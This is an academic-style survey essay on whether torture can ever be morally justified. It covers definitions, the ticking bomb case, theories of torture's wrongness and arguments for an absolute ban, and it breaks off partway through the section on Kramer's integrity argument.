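# Can torture ever be morally justified? The arguments for and against

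## What torture is and what it means to justify it

Torture is the deliberate infliction of severe suffering on a person, usually a captive, to get information or a confession, to punish, or to spread fear. International law forbids it without exception, and even the philosophers who would allow it in an emergency regard it as a great evil. They disagree with its absolute opponents about whether choosing that evil could ever be right. In 1764 Cesare Beccaria wrote the classic attack on legal torture, and in 1804 Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote the classic utilitarian defence of torture. Most of the debate today concerns terrorists who know about a coming attack.

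Some of the disagreement is about words. People who reject torture in all circumstances sometimes count fewer acts as torture than their opponents do, or have a different idea of what it takes for an act to be justified.

### Defining torture

The best-known legal definition is Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* (1984). It has four elements:

- There is severe pain or suffering, physical or mental.
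- Someone inflicts it intentionally.
- The act has a purpose such as getting information or a confession, punishing, intimidating or coercing, or else a motive of discrimination.
- A public official, or someone acting in an official capacity, inflicts the suffering, instigates it, or consents or acquiesces in it.

Pain that comes only from lawful sanctions does not count, and a separate article deals with cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture.

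Article 1 contains no measure of severity, and the line between torture and lesser ill-treatment is hard to draw. In *Ireland v United Kingdom* (1978), decided before the Convention existed, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a combination of interrogation methods that British agents had used in Northern Ireland, including hooding and sleep deprivation. It held that they were inhuman and degrading but lacked the intensity and cruelty that the word "torture" implies. In 2018 it declined to revise the judgment. The solicitor Benjamin Bestgen, in *Torture*, finds the ruling unconvincing because the interrogators meant to break their prisoners' will and extract confessions and information. On that view, the aim of the treatment matters as well as its intensity. J. M. Bernstein, in *Torture*, objects that the Convention leaves out non-state actors and torture done out of sadism. A treaty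 between states may have reason to concentrate on officials, but a moral definition must also cover private torturers such as kidnappers.

Seumas Miller builds a moral definition of torture one condition at a time in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Torture*. He starts with the intentional infliction of extreme physical suffering on a non-consenting, defenceless person. Burning someone is therefore not torture if it is accidental, if the person consents, or if the person could have physically prevented it. Miller thinks this definition is still too broad. He gives the example of a woman who, while being raped, bites into her attacker's face and causes him such agony that he finally stops. The man has not consented and has no defence against the pain, yet the woman is surely defending herself rather than torturing him.

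So Miller adds a condition about autonomy, a person's capacity to make and act on his own decisions. The torturer must use the suffering to intentionally and substantially curtail the victim's exercise of that capacity. Miller also says that torturers generally aim to break the victim's will. This can be limited, as when a thief tortured by police reveals where he hid the stolen goods, or extreme, as when Winston Smith in George Orwell's *1984* ends by willingly betraying the woman he loves. The definition doesn't require the torturer to succeed, so a prisoner who never talks has still been tortured.

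These additions may not deal with the biting case. The attacker stops because the pain has overwhelmed his decision to go on. That looks like a curtailment of his autonomy, though a brief one, and the woman certainly means to defeat his will. Miller would have to reply that the curtailment is not substantial enough.

Uwe Steinhoff, a philosopher who defends torture in a small range of cases, reaches the opposite conclusion about a similar example. He defines torture as the "knowing infliction of continuous or repeated extreme physical suffering" for any non-medical purpose, a definition that Gerald Lang (2017) quotes and examines in *Legitimating Torture?*. It makes no reference to defencelessness, consent or the breaking of the will. Steinhoff imagines a killer strangling a woman from the back seat of her car. She can't reach her gun, so she presses the hot cigarette lighter onto his hand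 until he lets go. By Steinhoff's definition, she has tortured him. Lang does not think this use of the word is clearly mistaken, but he warns that defencelessness may still help to explain why torture is wrong in the usual cases, even if an act can be torture without it.

If the definition we choose makes the woman with the lighter a torturer, then some torture is plainly permissible, and the view that all torture is wrong is false. If it doesn't, her case leaves that view untouched. Neither side should be content to win by definition, because the dispute that matters is about an interrogator inflicting extreme pain on a bound prisoner, which the definitions agree is torture.

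They also disagree about consent. Jeff McMahan, in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, imagines a machine that causes agony without bodily damage, which dictators use to force confessions. A man who wants to prove his endurance pays a regime's torturers to use it on him for an hour, and tells them to carry on even if he begs them to stop. (The journalist Christopher Hitchens similarly arranged for military trainers to waterboard him.) Miller does not count this as torture, because the man consents, but Steinhoff does. It is unclear whether Article 1 covers the case, since officials intentionally cause severe pain but for none of the listed purposes. McMahan calls it torture and uses it to argue against the absolute ban, because anyone who thinks torture is absolutely wrong must condemn both the volunteer and the people he paid, which seems absurd. But a defender of the ban can avoid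 this conclusion by including non-consent in the definition, as Miller does, so the example shows at most that the ban needs careful wording.

In a mock execution, captors make a prisoner believe that they are about to kill him. Article 1 covers this, because mental suffering is enough. Miller's definition, read strictly, does not, and he concedes that it needs extending if mental torture exists, as it appears to. But it is hard to extend the definition without including every case of extreme anguish. Suppose interrogators torture a man to make his friend, who can hear it from the next room, disclose something, and the friend suffers terribly. If the interrogators only pretend to torture the man, then surely they aren't torturing the friend either, though his anguish is the same. Miller suggests that the friend suffers indirectly, whereas the prisoner in a mock execution fears for his own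 life. He allows that a parent who listens to a child may be an exception.

Steinhoff sets a stricter standard for suffering. In a review of Steinhoff's 2013 book, *On the Ethics of Torture*, Gregory Fried notes that Steinhoff requires pain roughly equal to drilling on an exposed tooth nerve, discounts short shocks, and doubts that psychological pain counts at all. This standard excludes mock executions and much else that people ordinarily call torture. Steinhoff's definition therefore includes more kinds of victims than Miller's but fewer kinds of suffering. Fried does not contest the narrowness, because he thinks a successful defence of torture this severe would be decisive enough.

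The amputation is an easier case. A climber's arm is stuck in a crevice on a remote mountain, and a companion cuts it off to save him. Miller does not count this as torture, because the climber consents and his companion has no wish to break his will. Steinhoff's exception for medical purposes also excludes it, and the amputation serves none of the purposes listed in Article 1. A definition based on pain alone would wrongly count it as torture.

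Miller also separates torture from coercion. A robber's victim who hands over his wallet at gunpoint still makes a decision, and possibly a rational one. A policeman who drives back a crowd with an electric prod uses pain to coerce people, but they are not in his control. If he ties one of them to a chair and uses the prod repeatedly, he is torturing that person. Corporal punishment also differs from torture. A sentence of ten lashes has a fixed and public limit, and the person who carries it out does not normally aim to break the offender's will.

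### Kinds of torture

Most of the philosophical debate concerns interrogational torture, in which the torturer wants the victim to disclose information. Torturers may instead want to punish someone for what he has done, intimidate other people, or enjoy the victim's pain, but hardly anyone in the debate defends punitive, terrorising or sadistic torture. McMahan accepts that people can deserve to suffer, but finds the idea that they can deserve torture deeply repellent.

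Purely defensive torture appears mostly in philosophers' hypothetical examples. In *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, McMahan (2008) imagines a man about to kill a child and a bystander with a device that causes debilitating pain from a distance. The bystander keeps the man writhing for a quarter of an hour while the child escapes. The pain itself stops the threat, and the bystander needs nothing from the man. McMahan admits that few if any actual cases are like this, but the example separates pain that disables a person from pain that makes him do something. Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher, puts great weight on that difference, and holds that briefly incapacitating torture can be permissible while interrogational torture is always wrong.

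### What "justified" can mean

Calling an act justified can mean that it was morally permissible or that it was morally required. Defenders of torture in emergencies often shift between these meanings. McMahan writes of an extreme case that torture would be permissible "or perhaps even morally required". The second claim is much stronger, because it implies that an interrogator who refuses on moral grounds acts wrongly.

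An excuse is weaker than a permission. Someone with an excuse has acted wrongly, but his circumstances reduce or remove the blame. Fried wants to treat the rare hard case as excused. He writes that soldiers who fight in a just war might get medals and a parade, but that people should recoil from honouring a torturer like that, even one who saved a kidnapped child. He also grants that such a case could make torture "justified", so he does not fully separate excuse from justification.

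"Justified" is also ambiguous when captors are mistaken about the facts. Suppose they have excellent evidence of an impending attack and torture a known terrorist to find out about it, but there is no plot. McMahan calls the torture objectively wrong because no good could have come of it. It may still have been subjectively permissible, meaning it would have been objectively permissible if the captors' reasonable beliefs had been true.

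"Wrong" is ambiguous too. An act can be wrong in one respect and still be right all things considered, as when someone breaks a promise to take a stranger to hospital. Miller thinks that all torture is inherently wrong and that a few acts of torture may be right on balance. Kramer's position is similar, but he words it very differently, as Steinhoff explains in a review of Kramer's 2014 book, *Torture and Moral Integrity*. Kramer calls an act permissible only if no duty at all stands against it. An interrogator who has a duty not to torture and a weightier duty to prevent a calamity therefore acts impermissibly if he tortures, and does something worse if he refuses. This lets Kramer call himself an absolutist while holding that interrogational torture is sometimes obligatory. Steinhoff objects that, in normal terminology, Kramer permits torture as the lesser evil. Steinhoff seems to be right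 about the terminology, though it is still fair to ask whether the torturer in such a case has wronged the victim.

The answer depends partly on what has happened to the victim's rights. In *Justifying Harm*, David Rodin (2011) compares two cases. In one, a man kills a villain because nothing else will save the innocent person the villain is attacking. In the other, a man rushing to save an infant at the edge of a precipice knocks over a bystander and bruises his ribs. Both act justifiably. Philosophers say that the villain was *liable* to the harm, meaning that through his responsibility for a wrongful threat he had forfeited the right not to be harmed in order to stop it. Nobody owes him or his estate anything. The bystander kept his right and is owed an apology or some compensation. Harming him has only a *lesser-evil justification*, in which the need to prevent a much greater harm overrides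 a right that is still in force. (A person can also waive a right, as McMahan's volunteer does.) A defender of torture has to say which of these he means, because a captive whose right was overridden, rather than forfeited, has a complaint afterwards.

Moral theories differ over when, if ever, such a right can be overridden. Consequentialism is the view that the right act or rule is the one with the best overall results. Its opponents believe in constraints, which are limits on what one may do to a person, even to produce better results. Suppose the only way to spare one innocent person 101 minutes of torture is to torture another for 100 minutes. McMahan points out that a consequentialist could endorse this if everything else were equal, but a believer in constraints would not, because the gain is far too small.

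Absolutism about torture is the view that torture is wrong in every possible circumstance, however much harm it would prevent. Threshold deontology is the view that moral constraints hold until breaking them would prevent a great enough harm. A threshold deontologist would reject the 100-minute bargain but might accept torturing one person to save a city.

### The ticking bomb case

The standard example in the debate is a captive who knows where a bomb is. Michael Walzer used an early version in 1973, in which a political leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who knows, "or probably knows", the location of bombs in apartment buildings around the city. Later writers made the stakes higher and removed most of the doubt. In the usual form, a terrorist in custody has hidden a bomb, often a nuclear one, and refuses to say where it is. The case comes with these stipulations:

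1. The bomb is real and will soon go off unless someone disarms it.
2. It will kill a great many innocent people.
3. The captive is responsible for it and knows where it is.
4. There is no other way to find the bomb in time, and no time to evacuate.
5. Torture will make him reveal the location early enough, or at least offers a reasonable chance of it.
6. The captors know these things, or have very good grounds for believing them.

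Writers differ most over the fifth. In the version Miller discusses, set in London, the police know only that there is a reasonable chance the terrorist will talk. Writers also dispute whether a case with so many assumptions built into it is a fair test of anything.

Someone who accepts every stipulation and agrees that the captors should torture the man has agreed only that a single act of torture could be justified. Whether real situations ever meet those conditions is a separate question. Michael Davis holds that they do not, and concludes that torture is absolutely wrong "for all practical purposes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this position from absolutism proper. A practical absolutist can agree that torture would be right in the imaginary case but deny that anyone will ever face it.

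A third question is what the law should allow, and people who agree about whether a single act of torture can be justified disagree sharply about this. McMahan thinks that torture can be permissible but that the law should ban involuntary torture without exception. The American lawyer Alan Dershowitz argues for warrants that would authorise torture in extreme emergencies. Steinhoff (2006), in *Torture*, argues that torture is easier to justify than most philosophers admit, but he opposes such warrants. His later book distinguishes legalisation, which makes an act lawful in some cases, from institutionalisation, which means building roles, training and procedures for doing it. He accepts only legalisation.

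## What makes torture wrong, and whether it is worse than killing

People who agree that torture is a great evil disagree about why, and the reason affects what, if anything, could outweigh it. If torture is wrong only because it hurts, preventing more pain might justify it, but if it is wrong because of how the torturer treats his victim, it may not be possible to justify it by comparing amounts of pain.

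### Suffering and autonomy

The simplest explanation of why torture is wrong is that it hurts terribly. Miller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that this alone makes it evil. The explanation covers every kind of torture, whether the torturer wants information, revenge or amusement. It also covers the torture of infants and animals, who have no plans or loyalties for a torturer to attack. But if suffering is all that makes torture wrong, then torture differs from causing any other pain only in degree, and sparing other people enough pain could justify it.

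In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, David Luban (2005) raises a difficulty for this explanation. American bombs in Afghanistan and Iraq crushed people's limbs and burned their faces, which was far worse than anything then reported about American prisons. Yet people who regretted the bombing didn't feel the same horror about it as they did about torture. Luban grants that this looks irrational, but thinks the relationship between torturer and victim gives good reason for the horror.

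In a blog post, Alexander Pruss (2009) doubts that harm to the victim explains why torture is wrong. He argues that it would not be irrational to run through very painful but survivable flames to reach a chest containing $2.4 million, even if the chest would stay locked for forty years. He is inclined to say that torture is wrong because it is unloving. The example is weaker than it looks, because the runner, unlike a torture victim, chooses the pain and gains from it. But it does show that terrible pain can be worth bearing for the sake of one's later life, which is relevant to whether torture is worse than death.

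Miller counts the attack on a victim's autonomy as an evil separate from the pain. The damage to autonomy can last for years. Some survivors of prolonged torture in authoritarian states' prisons can no longer manage ordinary work or family life, whether or not they gave in to their torturers.

A review of Frances Kamm's *Ethics for Enemies* (2011) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* contains an example that separates the wrong of inflicting severe pain from the wrong of overwhelming someone's self-control. The reviewer imagines an army that puts unwilling conscripts through carefully graded ordeals of excruciating pain to strengthen their self-control. The conscripts may suffer as much as some torture victims, and they haven't consented either, but the army is trying to build up the capacity that a torturer tries to overwhelm. Someone might conceivably defend such training as a wartime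 routine without defending routine torture.

The argument from autonomy doesn't justify an absolute ban on torture, as Miller himself accepts. A prison sentence also takes away much of a person's autonomy, and for far longer than most torture lasts. According to Fried, Steinhoff replies that torture often fails to break the victim's will, and that plea bargaining and coercive detention, which most people accept, sometimes do break it.

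### The defenceless victim

Henry Shue, in *Torture* (1978), argued that torture is distinctively wrong because it is an assault on someone who can't defend himself. He was answering a comparison between torture and war. Mark Buha, in *Rule Utilitarian and Deontologist Perspectives on Comparisons of Torture and Killing*, sets out the steps of the comparison:

1. Killing someone in a just war destroys him totally.
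2. Torture usually destroys a person only in part, or incapacitates him for a time.
3. Total destruction is a greater harm than partial destruction.
4. So killing in a just war is a greater harm than torture usually is.
5. Killing in a just war is sometimes permissible.
6. So torture is sometimes permissible.

The conclusion follows only with the unstated premise that a lesser harm is permissible whenever a greater one is. Shue rejects this premise. In battle, each soldier can usually threaten the other until one of them dies, and the laws of war forbid attacks on people who take no part in the fighting. Torture, however, begins after the fight is over, when the prisoner can't shield himself, hit back or take the torturer by surprise. Mayerfeld (2008), in *In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture*, adds that this helplessness makes the victim's terror worse, and he calls torture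 cowardly as well as cruel.

Shue considers the objection that a prisoner under interrogation seems to have one defence left, because he can talk. If torturers are hurting someone to frighten other people, nothing he does will satisfy them, since they want him to suffer. Interrogation at least has a natural stopping point, but Shue doubts that it offers most victims a way out. A prisoner who knows nothing has nothing to disclose, and one who has disclosed everything can't prove it. Buha points out that an interrogator who wants to be sure will carry on for at least a little longer. A prisoner devoted to his cause can stop the pain only by betraying it, which Shue doesn't regard as an escape.

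Shue's argument about the devoted prisoner is hard to accept in the ticking bomb case. The bomber would betray his cause by talking, but his cause is mass murder and he ought to abandon it anyway. The argument is much more persuasive where the captors may have the wrong man or be mistaken about what he knows.

Steinhoff objects that it is sometimes permissible to attack the defenceless. His examples, as Fried summarises them, are artillery that fires from beyond the enemy's range and a police sniper who shoots an unarmed kidnapper as he is about to push a child off a roof. According to course notes from Pomona College, Shue treats the ability to fight back as a necessary condition for killing someone in a just war, whereas most people think posing a threat is enough. The kidnapper can't defend himself against the sniper, but he is plainly a threat. A prisoner under interrogation is less clearly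 one, since he is at most taking part in something threatening. Miller adds that someone who is physically helpless may still have some power. For example, the terrorist might bargain for immunity, and an official who knows that rescuers are an hour away has a reason to hold out.

Shue's argument applies to the torture of captives for any purpose, and most strongly to torture meant to terrorise. It applies poorly to McMahan's purely defensive case, in which the man in pain was about to kill a child. It also implies that execution is wrong, since a condemned man strapped to a table is just as defenceless. Buha uses defencelessness to distinguish torture from combat and from shooting a fleeing suspect, but not from execution. In 1978 Shue himself conceded that torture could be permissible in a case exactly like the ticking bomb, though he thought this had little bearing on real cases.

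### Forced self-betrayal

David Sussman argued in *What's Wrong with Torture?* (2005) that torture makes the victim both helpless and a participant in what happens to her. In a passage that McMahan quotes, he writes that it forces her to experience herself as "helpless yet complicit in her own violation".

On this view, the victim's pain is her own feeling, and it gives her an overwhelming urge to do whatever will end it. Because the torturer decides when the pain starts and stops, he can use that urge for his own ends. If she holds out, she must struggle against her own body. If she gives in, she is the one who speaks, and she may betray the people she loves. Bullets and bombs destroy a person's capacity to act, but they don't make her use it for the enemy. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Maureen Ramsay on torture*, Ramsay concludes that on accounts like this one, the structure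 of the relationship makes something torture, rather than the intensity of the pain.

Sussman's account fits interrogation and forced confession well. McMahan doubts that it fits much else, because someone who tortures to punish, to terrorise others or to disable an attacker doesn't need to make the victim's will serve his own. A defender of Sussman could reply that a man whose torturers want nothing from him may still find himself begging them to stop. Begging is humiliating, but it is harder to call it complicity when he gives them nothing they wanted.

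Critics also think Sussman exaggerates what torture does. He describes a victim who has been so taken over that she cares only about pleasing the torturer. Miller accepts that this can happen but denies that it is typical. Australian police handcuffed the criminal James Finch to a chair and beat him badly, but he told them nothing. The South African activist Steve Biko seems to have been ready to die rather than let his torturers break him. Sussman could plausibly reply that even these men had to fight their own bodies, but trying to turn someone against himself is less bad than succeeding. Kamm also rejects the claim that the victim's body becomes the torturer's instrument. Her reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* agrees and suggests a weaker claim, that the torturer controls the victim's body at least enough to keep her from stopping or attacking him.

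Sussman says that circumstances that might justify killing would not even begin to justify torture, but he reserves judgement on whether torture is absolutely wrong. McMahan considers an intermediate conclusion, that torture always wrongs its victim and so could only ever be justified as the lesser evil. He finds this a strange conclusion for a Kantian, someone who bases morality on respect for people as rational and responsible agents. The terrorist can avoid becoming an accomplice to his own violation by disclosing the location of the bomb, which morality already requires him to do. If he chooses not to, McMahan doesn't see how he can complain.

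### Domination

Luban explains the special horror of torture in political terms, as tyranny on the smallest scale, in which one person rules another absolutely. Severe pain isolates the victim by shrinking her attention to her own body. It terrifies her, since the impulse to escape pain is indistinguishable from panic. It also humiliates her, because the torturer makes her scream and beg and then watches. Luban describes the encounter as a perverse parody of intimacy, in which the torturer attends to the victim's body as closely as a lover would.

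Luban supports this with the history of torture's uses. Victors tortured captives for the pleasure of reliving their victory, dictators to frighten their opponents, kings to punish, and judges to extract confessions. The courts of ancient Greece and Rome allowed slaves to testify only under torture, and Luban accepts the historian Moses Finley's explanation that this rule marked the absolute difference between a slave and even the lowliest free person. All these uses offend against the liberal idea that governments have limited powers and every person has dignity. Luban uses "liberal" broadly enough to include most American conservatives. He thinks the only purpose a liberal could conceivably accept is gathering intelligence about future attacks, though he goes on to argue that the picture of a reluctant, humane torturer is a dangerous delusion.

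Luban writes that liberals who tolerate any torture tend to prefer methods that do not maim the body, such as sleep deprivation and stress positions, and he calls this an "undeniable moderation". Jessica Wolfendale objects that he seems to accept that these methods are less severe. Her objection is especially strong against Luban because, on his own account, the evil of torture lies in isolating, terrorising and humiliating someone, which a captor can do without leaving a mark.

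Domination also comes in degrees. The French jurist Olivier de Frouville points out that a detainee tortured at a police station can still hope to complain to a senior officer, a judge or a lawyer, so the law remains present as a third party. In a secret prison there is no third party. Luban's account therefore explains well why torture by governments is so bad, but it is less helpful for judging a desperate father who beats a kidnapper to find his daughter. The father dominates the man for an hour, which is certainly a wrong of the kind Luban describes, but it is not obvious that this wrong must outweigh the child's life.

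### Dignity and trust in the world

The writer Jean Améry, whom the SS tortured in Belgium in 1943, wrote in *At the Mind's Limits* that a prisoner loses his trust in the world with the first blow. He meant the everyday confidence that other people will respect the boundaries of one's body, and that someone will help if they don't.

J. M. Bernstein builds a theory of dignity on Améry's testimony. In a 2013 lecture, he argues that the Nazis showed that dignity can be taken away, which many philosophers deny. In his view, a person's dignity depends on her sense of her own worth and on other people who recognise it, from those who love her as a child to those who care for her corpse. Control over her body is fundamental to it. Bernstein writes elsewhere that if my body is not mine, then nothing is. A torturer cuts the victim off from her body, which still reacts but which she no longer controls.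 This can destroy her standing as a person in her own eyes. Bernstein thinks that rape does the same, and he counts it as a form of torture.

McMahan complains that appealing to "human dignity" is usually just "a rhetorical gesture" that people could make in support of any moral belief. Bernstein avoids at least part of this criticism because he explains what dignity is and how someone can lose it. His account also covers more cases than Sussman's, since a torturer who wants no information can destroy someone's trust in the world just as thoroughly. But if dignity depends on how people treat one another, some victims will lose more of it than others, and some may recover it. An hour of pain that a kidnapper could end by speaking may not destroy him in the way that months in a secret prison might.

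Bernstein concludes that torture is always wrong. His argument for an absolute ban is mainly about the state. If a government may torture its citizens, he argues, there is no effective limit on what it may do to them, and the rule of law loses its meaning. Yet he also writes that if a kidnapper had left Bernstein's children somewhere to die and he had no other way of finding them, he would torture the man and would feel morally justified. He treats this as a fantasy that depends on ignoring the alternatives, such as skilled questioning. Those alternatives are a reason to doubt that the situation would arise, but they give no reason to think that the father would be acting wrongly if it did. Nor does the argument about the rule of law, because it concerns what governments may do and the father is a private individual.

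### Is torture worse than killing?

Many opponents of torture think it is harder to justify than killing. Michael Davis, whom Miller quotes, says that if either torture or premature death is the greater evil, "it is certainly torture". Sussman also thinks we have a stronger moral presumption against torture than against homicide. McMahan says this view is nearly universal, but he finds it puzzling because even the most intense torture, if short enough, can be less bad for the victim than death.

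Miller concludes that torture is sometimes worse than killing and sometimes less bad. A victim would presumably rather be dead during the torture, but that doesn't mean death would be better for him overall. The torture might be brief, he might never give in, and he might go on to live a long and happy life. After torture, there is often still a chance that the victim will recover his autonomy, but killing him ends it for good. But torture can be worse than death if it lasts for the rest of someone's life or effectively destroys him as a person, and torturing an innocent person to death is worse than murder, because it includes murder.

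Steinhoff goes further and argues that killing is usually worse than most forms of torture. He thinks most of us would choose torture over death for ourselves or for someone we love. In reply to studies of the lasting damage torture can cause, he points out that killing leaves all its victims dead. He also thinks our vocabulary misleads us. We call an unjustified killing "murder" and a justified one "self-defence", but we have no separate word for justified torture, so "torture" already sounds like a condemnation. Fried finds the main claim cogent but notes that it is made from the victim's perspective, not the torturer's.

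Being worse to suffer is different from being worse to do. A fatal car accident is worse for its victim than a beating, but the person who gives the beating may have acted far more wrongly than the driver. Even among deliberate acts, the more harmful one can be easier to justify. Most people think the police may shoot an armed attacker to save his victim, but hardly anyone thinks they may rape him to make him stop, even if he would rather suffer that than die. So even if someone would prefer torture to death, torture is not necessarily the lesser wrong. Shue can therefore accept that killing does more harm than torture usually does, and still deny that torture is permissible wherever killing is.

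Miller claims only that if an act of torture does less harm than an act of killing, the killing is morally worse "other things being equal". Shue and Sussman deny that other things are equal. Shue thinks that torture is an assault on the defenceless, and Sussman thinks that it turns the victim against himself. The question is whether differences like these can outweigh the greater harm of death.

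McMahan gives an example in which torture seems easier to justify than killing. An agent of a vicious regime is torturing a captured rebel on an island a hundred yards offshore, using a device that causes agony without physical damage. The rebel's friends reach the mainland shore but need an hour to get a boat. They have rifles and a similar device that works at a distance. They can let the torture continue, shoot the agent, or use the device to keep him in helpless agony until they arrive. McMahan argues that if they may shoot him, they may certainly use the device, which is just as effective and does him much less harm. He thinks they are required to use it, because shooting him would violate the usual ban on causing more harm than necessary, and doing nothing would abandon their friend.

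This is good evidence that deliberately causing agony is not always worse than killing. It doesn't settle the question for interrogation, because the friends want nothing from the agent except that he stop. They disable his will, whereas an interrogator manipulates the captive's will. McMahan agrees that this difference may matter somewhat, but doubts that it could make one act absolutely wrong and the other permissible. Philosophers call killing an attacker in self-defence eliminative harming, because it only removes a threat. They call an interrogator's torture of a captive opportunistic harming, because the interrogator harms him to gain something from him. McMahan is inclined to think that opportunistic harming is worse when the harm is equal and the victim is innocent, but not that the distinction is decisive when the victim is culpable.

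Suppose we change the island case so that the device hurting the captured rebel will switch off if the agent dies or says a password. The agent's enemies can either shoot him or hurt him for five minutes until he says it. On Sussman's account, they have a reason to prefer shooting him, because the pain would make him act against his own will. But if they are entitled to kill him, and he would much rather endure the pain than die, it is hard to see for whose sake they should shoot him. A defender of Sussman could say that some ways of treating people are wrong whatever they would prefer, as with the police and the attacker. That may be right, but it needs further argument, and the agent's preference for staying alive is a strong reason against it.

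Kamm accepts that torturing someone briefly can be better than killing him, if killing him would have been justified. But she notes that some people would rather die than endure the humiliation of even a short torture. That preference could change what the captors ought to do to a particular prisoner. She also notes that torture may be more repulsive than killing. This explains some of our reluctance to torture but doesn't show that the reluctance is correct, since people find many permissible things repulsive, including some kinds of surgery. According to her reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she also suggests that the moral problem may lie in harming a wrongdoer after he has acted, and not in torture as such. If so, beating the terrorist after he has planted the bomb is harder to justify than beating him just as badly while he is planting it. The reviewer sees no significant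 difference between the two beatings.

McMahan thinks killing is justified far more often than torture mainly because killing is often necessary to stop an attack. Torture hardly ever is, because a person who can be tortured has usually been overpowered already. This explanation concerns how often each act is necessary, so it doesn't show that torture is worse when both would work. Fried thinks torture is worse than killing in a historical sense, because at present torture, rather than killing, threatens the principles on which liberal democracy depends. That gives societies a reason to fear torture more than killing, even if a particular victim would rather be tortured than killed.

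Even if torture is worse than killing, it doesn't follow that torture is always wrong. Killing is sometimes permissible, and an act that is harder to justify than killing might be permissible when even more is at stake. Kantians and natural law theorists who support a total ban therefore have to show that no gain, however large, could justify torture.

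## The case for an absolute moral ban

An absolute ban on torture can't rest on how much harm torture does, because a great enough gain would outweigh any amount of harm. Its defenders need to find something wrong with torturing a person that no benefit can make up for. Charles Fried, an American legal philosopher, once doubted that any ban could be so strict. In 1978 he wrote that it "seems fanatical" to forbid killing an innocent person when that would save a whole nation. In a later essay, *Heaven*, he withdraws the exception. By then he and his son Gregory had written *Because It Is Wrong*, which argues that nobody may torture anyone, even to prevent a disaster. (Gregory Fried's review of Steinhoff is less strict.)

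### The Kantian argument

Immanuel Kant held that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in other people, as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" Charles Fried understands the capacity to choose one's own goals and to deliberate about right and wrong. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We must always respect other people's capacity for choice.
2. A torturer aims to overwhelm that capacity with pain.
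3. Nobody can respect a capacity while aiming to overwhelm it.
4. So a torturer never treats his victim as an end.
5. The duty to treat people as ends limits what we may do in pursuit of any goal, so the importance of a goal can't override it.
6. So torture is always wrong.

Fried distinguishes torture from killing in battle. A soldier kills to stop an enemy who stands in his way, whereas a torturer keeps his enemy alive and attacks his ability to choose. Ben Juratowitch reaches the same conclusion in *Torture Is Always Wrong* (2008). As Mayerfeld summarises the essay, torture violates a prisoner's autonomy because the torturer inflicts suffering calculated to break his will, and it violates his dignity because it turns him into "a suffering instrument of the torturer". Neither argument depends on the prisoner's innocence. A terrorist can also make choices, so the ban protects him as much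 as anyone.

It is doubtful that every torturer aims to overwhelm his victim's capacity for choice. Fried says that someone who makes an offer you can't refuse is appealing to your ability to choose, but pain can work the same way. An interrogator might hurt a captive for a minute, stop, and let him decide whether he wants more. The choice is terrible, but the captive may still be making it. Fried could reply that extreme pain always takes over a person's mind while it lasts, which is plausible. But a paramedic who sedates a violent patient against his will also deliberately overwhelms his capacity for choice, and most people think this is permissible if it protects others. The difference must be that the interrogator uses the captive, while the paramedic does not use the patient. The argument then depends on whether captors use a man *merely* as a means when all they want from him is information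 he already has a duty to give.

*The Kantian Case Against Torture* (2015) challenges the common assumption that Kant's ethics requires an absolute moral ban on torture. It examines several arguments for this view and finds none of them sound, though it holds that Kantian ethics supports a strong legal ban. Christine Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* (1986) suggests another way for a Kantian to reject an absolute moral ban. Kant denied that we may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Korsgaard argues that the duty to treat people as ends describes how we should live together in an ideal world, and that we may sometimes depart from it when dealing with evil. She was writing about lies, and torture is a far greater departure, but a Kantian who accepts her view of lying needs a separate reason to rule out every exception for torture.

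### Never intending damage

Natural law theorists start from basic goods, which are things worth having for their own sake. Patrick Lee defended an absolute ban on this basis in *Interrogational Torture* (2006), and Christopher Tollefsen, in a 2009 essay for Public Discourse, sets out the reasoning:

1. Life and health are basic human goods.
2. It is always wrong to intend to damage or destroy another person's life or health, even for the sake of something good.
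3. Health, broadly understood, includes "personal integrity", the working order of the emotions, judgement and will that lets someone govern her own life.
4. Torture is the intentional damaging of a person's bodily health or personal integrity.
5. So torture is always wrong.

The word "intend" is essential here. A person may injure an attacker in self-defense, and a judge may impose a prison sentence that ruins a convict's health, without either aiming at the damage. An executioner does aim at death, so Tollefsen rejects capital punishment along with mercy killing. An interrogator who tortures aims at damage in one of two ways. He may want the captive to talk to avoid further damage, or he may want to break the captive down until he can no longer hold out.

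The argument is strongest against slow, undramatic cruelty. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials authorised a list of harsh interrogation methods, many of which leave no lasting mark. Tollefsen accepts that an interrogator could use almost any one of them alone without intending to break the prisoner. But using them together for weeks looks very much like a plan to destroy a prisoner's control over himself, and Tollefsen concludes that it was torture.

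A short burst of pure pain is a harder case for Tollefsen. McMahan imagines a machine that causes agony without bodily damage. Suppose captors use it for a minute on a man who keeps his wits, dislikes it intensely and decides to talk. They intended to cause severe pain, but not to injure him or disable his judgement. Tollefsen allows interrogators to use some discomfort as an inducement, so he has to explain why greater pain isn't just a stronger inducement. He could say that agony always damages self-control, at least for a while, but then it would also be wrong to use McMahan's long-range pain device on a man who is about to kill a child, because the device works by taking away his self-control. Shooting the man might still be permissible, as long as his death was only a side effect of stopping him, and it would be strange to allow that but forbid a method that leaves him alive.

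### The torturer's integrity

Matthew Kramer's argument concerns what torture does to the torturer's own moral standing. Steinhoff quotes the main passages of it in his review, and the steps are these:

1. An interrogational torturer uses a person's vulnerability to severe pain to direct his conduct in minute detail.
2. In doing so, he takes up a position of "godlike dominion" over another human being.
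3. Anyone who takes up that position sullies his own moral integrity, however good his purpose.
4. Everyone has a duty not to do this, and no emergency cancels the duty.
5. So interrogational torture is always wrong.

This is Kramer's ground for distinguishing between making an attacker stop and making a captive act.

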